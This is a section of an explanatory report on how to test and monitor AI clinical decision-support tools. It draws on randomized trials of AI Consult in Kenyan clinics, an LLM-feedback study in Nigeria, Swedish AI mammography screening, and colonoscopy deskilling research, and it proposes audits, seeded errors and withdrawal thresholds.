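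The registration for *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) specifies that the main test will include every eligible participant, whatever their first answer was. Analyzing only people who started out wrong, the only ones who could gain from right advice, could make the comparison unfair. If the advisor has already influenced the first answers, the people who started out wrong with it may differ from those who started out wrong without it. Cao's public registration leaves the smallest detectable effect blank and keeps the analysis plan private, so readers will find it harder to judge a result of "no difference".

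Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating the experiment in advance with an ideal decision-maker. If it would barely outperform the AI advisor working alone, as in the hotel-review study that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, the designer should choose different cases before using physicians' time.

### What could still mislead

An experiment can follow all these steps and still give the wrong idea of what will happen in a hospital.

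| Threat | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No real stakes | Physicians may accept advice because mistakes harm nobody | Penalize errors in proportion to their loss, and have physicians justify some decisions to a senior colleague |
| Short sessions | Habits and alert fatigue have no time to develop | Bring the same people back over several weeks, with a few errors in each session |
| Novices standing in for experts | They may have less knowledge with which to catch errors | Recruit some of the people who will use the advisor, and report results by experience |
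| Immediate feedback | Physicians learn which advice to trust faster than they could at work | Hold back the results until the last session |
| One model version | The next version may make different errors | Save all the advice, and repeat a short version of the test after each update |

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, suggests that participants may have agreed with the AI more because their mistakes had no consequences. Penalties like those in Chupak and colleagues' trial partly address this, but the largest is 37.5 cents, whereas a physician's mistake can kill a patient. Having to justify a decision is closer to what physicians face at work, and Dratsch also suggests making people feel accountable as a safeguard against automation bias.

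Testing an advisor with novices can make it look worse or better than testing it with experts would. The inexperienced radiologists accepted more wrong advice than the experts did, but novices also have more to gain from right advice, which could exaggerate the advisor's benefit. In the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the direction of the bias from cheap online samples may be unpredictable.

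Users may not notice when a change of model makes the advice worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which the AI's reliability declined from one block of cases to the next. Afterward, only 12.5% of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The designer should therefore keep a fixed set of cases for comparing versions, including some that the old version got right, because an update can introduce errors in those too.

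## Testing in real work and monitoring after launch

An experiment with simulated patients can show whether physicians catch wrong advice, but not whether real patients get better. One AI advisor, AI Consult, has been tested in two large studies with real patients at the same group of clinics. Clinicians who had it made fewer errors in the first study, but in the second, their patients did about as well as patients of clinicians without it.

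Penda Health runs the clinics, which are in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built the tool and what happened when officers used it.

### How AI Consult works

In the first version, released in February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt the software to work in the background. When an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

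Green appears as a check mark and means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up about a serious concern. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

The alerts were hard to time well. Penda considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early design had no green check mark, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. In another design, acknowledging a red alert made the software check the half-written notes again, which could trigger another alert. After launch, staff watching officers at work found that replies had become too slow to be useful, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

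### The first test: fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have raised without showing them. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. The table covers the main period, which began in March.

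| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

The tool had less effect in the first month. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert of any kind was still red. At the start it was 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found most of them sound, and began pushing officers to use them. They appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and asked officers to write their notes before the patient left the room.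 They also told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'.

The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period. Coaching probably helped, but engineers also made the tool faster and more reliable in the meantime. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

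Officers also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first alert of any kind was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Those with the tool were avoiding some problems before it flagged them, or at least writing notes that no longer triggered red alerts.

But a left-in-red rate can also be too low. By the end of the study, the 10% of officers with the lowest rates left nothing in red. Some red alerts are wrong, so an officer who clears every alert is either following some bad advice or typing whatever makes the alert go away. A manager who rewards low rates should also check how often officers reject alerts that are wrong.

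The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose treatment alert ended red, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. The colors therefore help identify the visits more likely to contain errors, but an officer who treats a green check mark as proof that the treatment is right will often be mistaken.

The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The extra 3.4 minutes per visit add up to roughly 47 minutes for each treatment error avoided, though that time also prevented other kinds of error. The extra time is worthwhile if the error is dangerous, but not if it is a missing line of advice and the waiting room is full.

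The error findings warrant caution for two reasons. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. The doctors also saw only the written record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

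### The second test: no clear change for patients

A randomized trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable drug.

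Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant.

The raw figures lean against the tool and the adjusted ones lean toward it, probably because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, from 4% to 3% at the first and from 1% to 0.75% at the second. If 60% of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic but only 30% of the others do, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool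 and 1.9% without it, even though the tool helps at both clinics. In the trial, the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain.

The written records improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating on each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But the trial found no clear improvement in the decisions it tracked, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether officers treated newly found high blood pressure.

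### Why better notes didn't become better outcomes

The simplest reading is that the tool doesn't help patients. The trial can't establish this, because so few treatments failed. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect for a pop-up. Using the sample-size formula from the clot experiment, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would require

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984) ÷ (0.020 − 0.016)² ≈ 17,300

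Multiplying by 1.5, the researchers' allowance for each officer treating many patients, gives about 26,000 patients per group, or 52,000 in total. The trial had only about a 22% chance of detecting such a fall with the number of patients it had.

The real effect could easily be even smaller. Suppose every treatment failure comes from a treatment error and every error is equally likely to cause one. The 13% reduction in errors from the first study would then lower failures from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that difference takes about 139,000 patients, the number that Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. So the two tests don't contradict each other, because the second would probably have missed the benefit found in the first even if it was real.

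Most of the errors also do little harm. The doctors in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but in the trial, treatment failed for only one patient in 50. Many primary care patients recover whatever the officer prescribes. An advisor that prevents many errors will therefore improve the notes far more than patients' health, unless it is especially good at catching the dangerous ones.

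Some of the outcome measures may count good care as failure. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received unsuitable drugs were less likely to go elsewhere for care (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they expected. If the tool's advice leads an officer not to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold, the patient may come back three days later, still coughing, and the trial may record a treatment failure.

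Attention is another possible explanation. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Penda had pushed hard for officers to use the tool in the first study, but nobody offered incentives to use it in the trial. Under-reliance may therefore have prevented much of the benefit. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a newer model would presumably give better advice, but better advice won't help much if officers act on only part of it.

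The tool might also have distracted officers from other parts of their work. Officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%), possibly for this reason, but Agweyu and colleagues suspect that the tool led officers to classify some patients as already diabetic instead of at risk. The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups and patients were equally satisfied, so there is little evidence that the alerts drew officers' attention away from patients.

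Finally, some officers without the tool may have used it in the first study and kept what they learned, and they shared clinics with colleagues who still had it. Either would make the groups more alike. The figures directly establish only one of these explanations, the shortage of events.

### When reviewers see only the notes

A study in Nigeria gives more reason to doubt ratings based on written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, then rated both of the worker's plans without knowing which was which.

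The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback improved care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. The feedback slightly reduced the number of missing drugs, but it also led workers to order more tests that the physicians considered useless.

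Three academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients. By their ratings, the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a drop of about 4 points, again within the range of chance. The academic doctors had more training, so they may have been right about some long-term risks. But neither they nor the language model could see what the health worker had failed to ask or write down.

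The health workers didn't filter the advice well. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move the worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as toward them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their choices closer to the physician's. This seriously undermines the assumption that a person in charge will keep the good advice and discard the rest.

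The results suggest that a designer should have someone examine at least some patients independently. They don't apply directly to AI Consult, which uses different instructions and was tested with different staff.

### A trial in which the AI saved attention

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a more encouraging case. Two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software marked suspicious areas.

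Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work. If the saving came entirely from dropping second readings, only about 12% of scans still had two readers.

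AI Consult gave officers extra text to read during every visit that raised a concern. The Swedish system instead reduced the work on scans that were probably normal by keeping the second reader for only the riskiest ones. This applied the sorting of checks described earlier on a large scale. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from sorting and how much from the marks on the scans, because the AI group had both.

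The radiologists' task was also easier to improve and measure. A radiologist reads one kind of image and looks for one disease, and the AI has the same image. A clinical officer may see a baby with a fever and then an adult with chest pain, and the AI has only what the officer typed. Detecting a cancer depends much more directly on the radiologist's decision than a patient's recovery does on the clinical officer's.

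Even in this trial, the effect on health is less certain than the effect on detection. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 cancers appeared between screenings with AI and 93 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. Given this result, the lighter workload probably didn't lead radiologists to miss many more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

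### Following reliance as workload changes

A successful trial covers one version of an advisor, one group of staff and a few months, so a hospital needs to keep measuring after launch. It can start measuring before staff see any alerts by running the advisor in shadow mode. This shows how many alerts to expect on a busy evening and how many errors staff make without the advisor.

Shadow mode raises an ethical problem. In Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing an officer who didn't have the tool. The software had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer couldn't see them. Nobody can know whether the patient would have lived if the officer had seen them. A hospital that records silent alerts should decide in advance whether someone will review the most serious ones in time to act.

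Once the advisor is live, the hospital should record how often staff accept and override each kind of advice, split by the number of patients waiting at the time. It should also record whether each alert appeared on the screen. Early in the study, when red alerts weren't reliably visible, an infant with low oxygen died in the AI Consult group, and Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer had seen the alerts.

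Suppose physicians accept 85% of an AI's flags on quiet shifts and 93% on busy ones. They may be checking less on busy shifts, or those shifts may bring more patients whose problem is obvious. Comparing the same kind of flag on both kinds of shift removes some of the difference in patients. Someone still has to review the cases to find out whether the extra acceptances are mistakes.

### Auditing the advice that people accept

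Hospitals tend to review overrides because disagreements are easy to find in the records. Over-reliance is harder to find because it occurs among the flags that physicians accepted, where the records show no disagreement.

Designers also can't rely on complaints to reveal problems. Over ten weeks and nearly 40,000 visits, Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, while doctors who reviewed patient records found treatment errors in about half of the records they reviewed. The safety reports helped explain the worst cases, but a designer who counted only those reports would conclude that errors were rare.

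An audit has to be large to show that harmful advice is rare. Before expanding the first version of AI Consult, Penda reviewed 100 random cases, rated the 99 with adequate notes and found no harmful advice. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. In the later trial, the family physicians judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, 11 of them clearly so. The version and the kind of case had changed, so the advice hadn't necessarily got worse. But in a busy hospital, even a rate of harmful advice low enough for an audit of 100 cases to easily miss would mean hundreds of bad recommendations a year.

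Comparing shifts takes even more cases. If 3% of accepted flags are wrong on quiet shifts and 7% on busy ones, the hospital must audit about 460 accepted flags from each kind of shift to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should therefore concentrate its audits on advice that could kill someone, such as starting a blood thinner, and take a smaller random sample of everything else, including patients the advisor did not flag.

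The reviewers shouldn't see the advice until they have formed their own opinion. For a few cases, they should also talk to the patient or repeat the examination, as the physicians in Nigeria did.

The hospital also has to monitor the advisor, because even staff who use their time very well can do badly if it keeps sending them to the wrong patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who developed it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hospital's routine use had not revealed the problem.

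### Seeded errors in a working hospital

When an advisor is good, audits find few dangerous errors, so it is hard to tell whether staff would catch one. Airports have a similar problem because baggage screeners rarely see a bomb. Some airports use software that inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterward. A hospital could insert wrong advice in the same way, but if staff missed the error, a patient could die, for example from a wrongly prescribed blood thinner.

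Showing a physician a wrong recommendation while she treats a real patient is very hard to justify. The software could block any resulting drug order, but the block might fail, and the false advice could still affect what she tells the patient or which tests she orders. Hiding a correct alert to see whether she notices the problem unaided is no better, because it takes protection away from a patient who needs it.

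Testing with fictional or past patients is safer. A radiologist can read an old scan among today's scans without noticing anything unusual. An emergency physician would notice that a case had no patient, so she could instead judge a few old cases on a screen during her shift, including some on busy evenings if colleagues can cover for her. Another option is the arrangement in Nigeria, where one person makes a plan with the advisor and someone else treats the patient.

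The hospital should tell staff that it uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. It should reveal each error soon after staff have handled the case. Managers should use the results to improve the advisor and the workload, not to punish individuals. Each person will see too few seeded errors to be judged fairly on them.

The tests also take time from patients, half an hour a week for ten seeded cases at 3 minutes each. At that rate, a hospital needs about 34 weeks to collect the 340 responses that would reveal a fall in the catch rate from 60% on quiet shifts to 45% on busy ones. More frequent testing would give an answer sooner but might make people start rejecting good advice.

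### Checking whether people can still do it alone

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice. It makes people worse at checking the advice and leaves them unprepared when the advisor is unavailable.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine at their clinics, and in 22.4% afterward. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, computer scientist Catherine Menon called this the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling.

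Other experts were less convinced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that other factors might have influenced the findings. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so patients or working conditions could have changed. A commentator quoted by The Hospitalist said that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. This objection is weaker for an average over several clinics than for one doctor's rate, and he still considered the result a signal.

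A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
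| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill, since a fall to about 23% for the experienced doctors would also fit the data. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling.

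The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations done without AI during a period when the doctors were using it for other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues removed AI altogether and then measured a long run of examinations, so any lost skill had time to return. Together, the studies suggest that deskilling may be temporary. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up its advisor, but less so for one whose advisor stops working for a single night, because its physicians would have no time to recover their skills.

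Unaided checks should therefore take place while people still use the advisor every day. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 290 unaided decisions in each period, which it could get by having 20 physicians each decide 15 old cases. It should take the first measurement before launch so that it has a baseline for later ones.

The same method could show whether AI Consult's users learned something lasting. Penda could hide the alerts from some experienced users for a few weeks while someone else watched for the serious ones. If these officers' first alerts were still red in only 35% of visits, their learning would have lasted, but a return to 45% would mean they had been depending on the tool.

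### When to change or withdraw the advisor

A hospital should decide before launch which results would lead it to change or stop using the system, because people who have spent a year installing a system tend to find reasons to keep it. The AI Consult trial had an independent safety board that reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. A hospital could give a similar board the same role for as long as it uses the system.

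The threshold should allow for chance. Suppose the hospital accepts that 2% of the blood thinner advice its physicians follow will be wrong. If it audits 150 such cases a month, it should expect to find three errors. Chance alone would produce eight or more in only about one month in 85, so eight is a sensible threshold. If the true rate tripled to 6%, the audit would find eight or more in about two months out of three.

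If wrong advice plausibly contributed to even one death or other serious harm, the hospital should suspend that kind of advice while it investigates, without waiting for these calculations. For problems that develop more slowly, it can usually try to fix them before suspending the advice.

| Signal | First change to make | When to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept more wrong advice on busy shifts | Send fewer flags, or give some to a colleague | Dangerous errors still get through |
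| Staff ignore alerts that are mostly right | Fix delays and timing, then coach | Use stays low and the alerts keep taking time |
| The advisor makes more errors after an update | Return to the previous version | The previous version is unavailable or no longer accurate |
| Staff miss seeded errors | Make the evidence easier to check | They keep missing errors that could kill |
| Unaided accuracy falls | Schedule regular work without the advisor | The loss outweighs the benefit of the advice |
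| Total harm is higher than in a comparison group | Suspend the advice responsible | No safe use remains |

The list does not include the lack of a proven benefit for patients, because a single hospital will rarely have enough patients to prove one. The hospital can still withdraw an advisor that takes time without improving decisions or reducing workload.

Switching the advisor off also has risks, because physicians who have come to depend on it to notice clots could miss them on a busy evening. Except in an emergency, the hospital should remove one kind of advice at a time, start on quiet shifts, and bring in extra staff until physicians' unaided accuracy returns to its pre-launch level.
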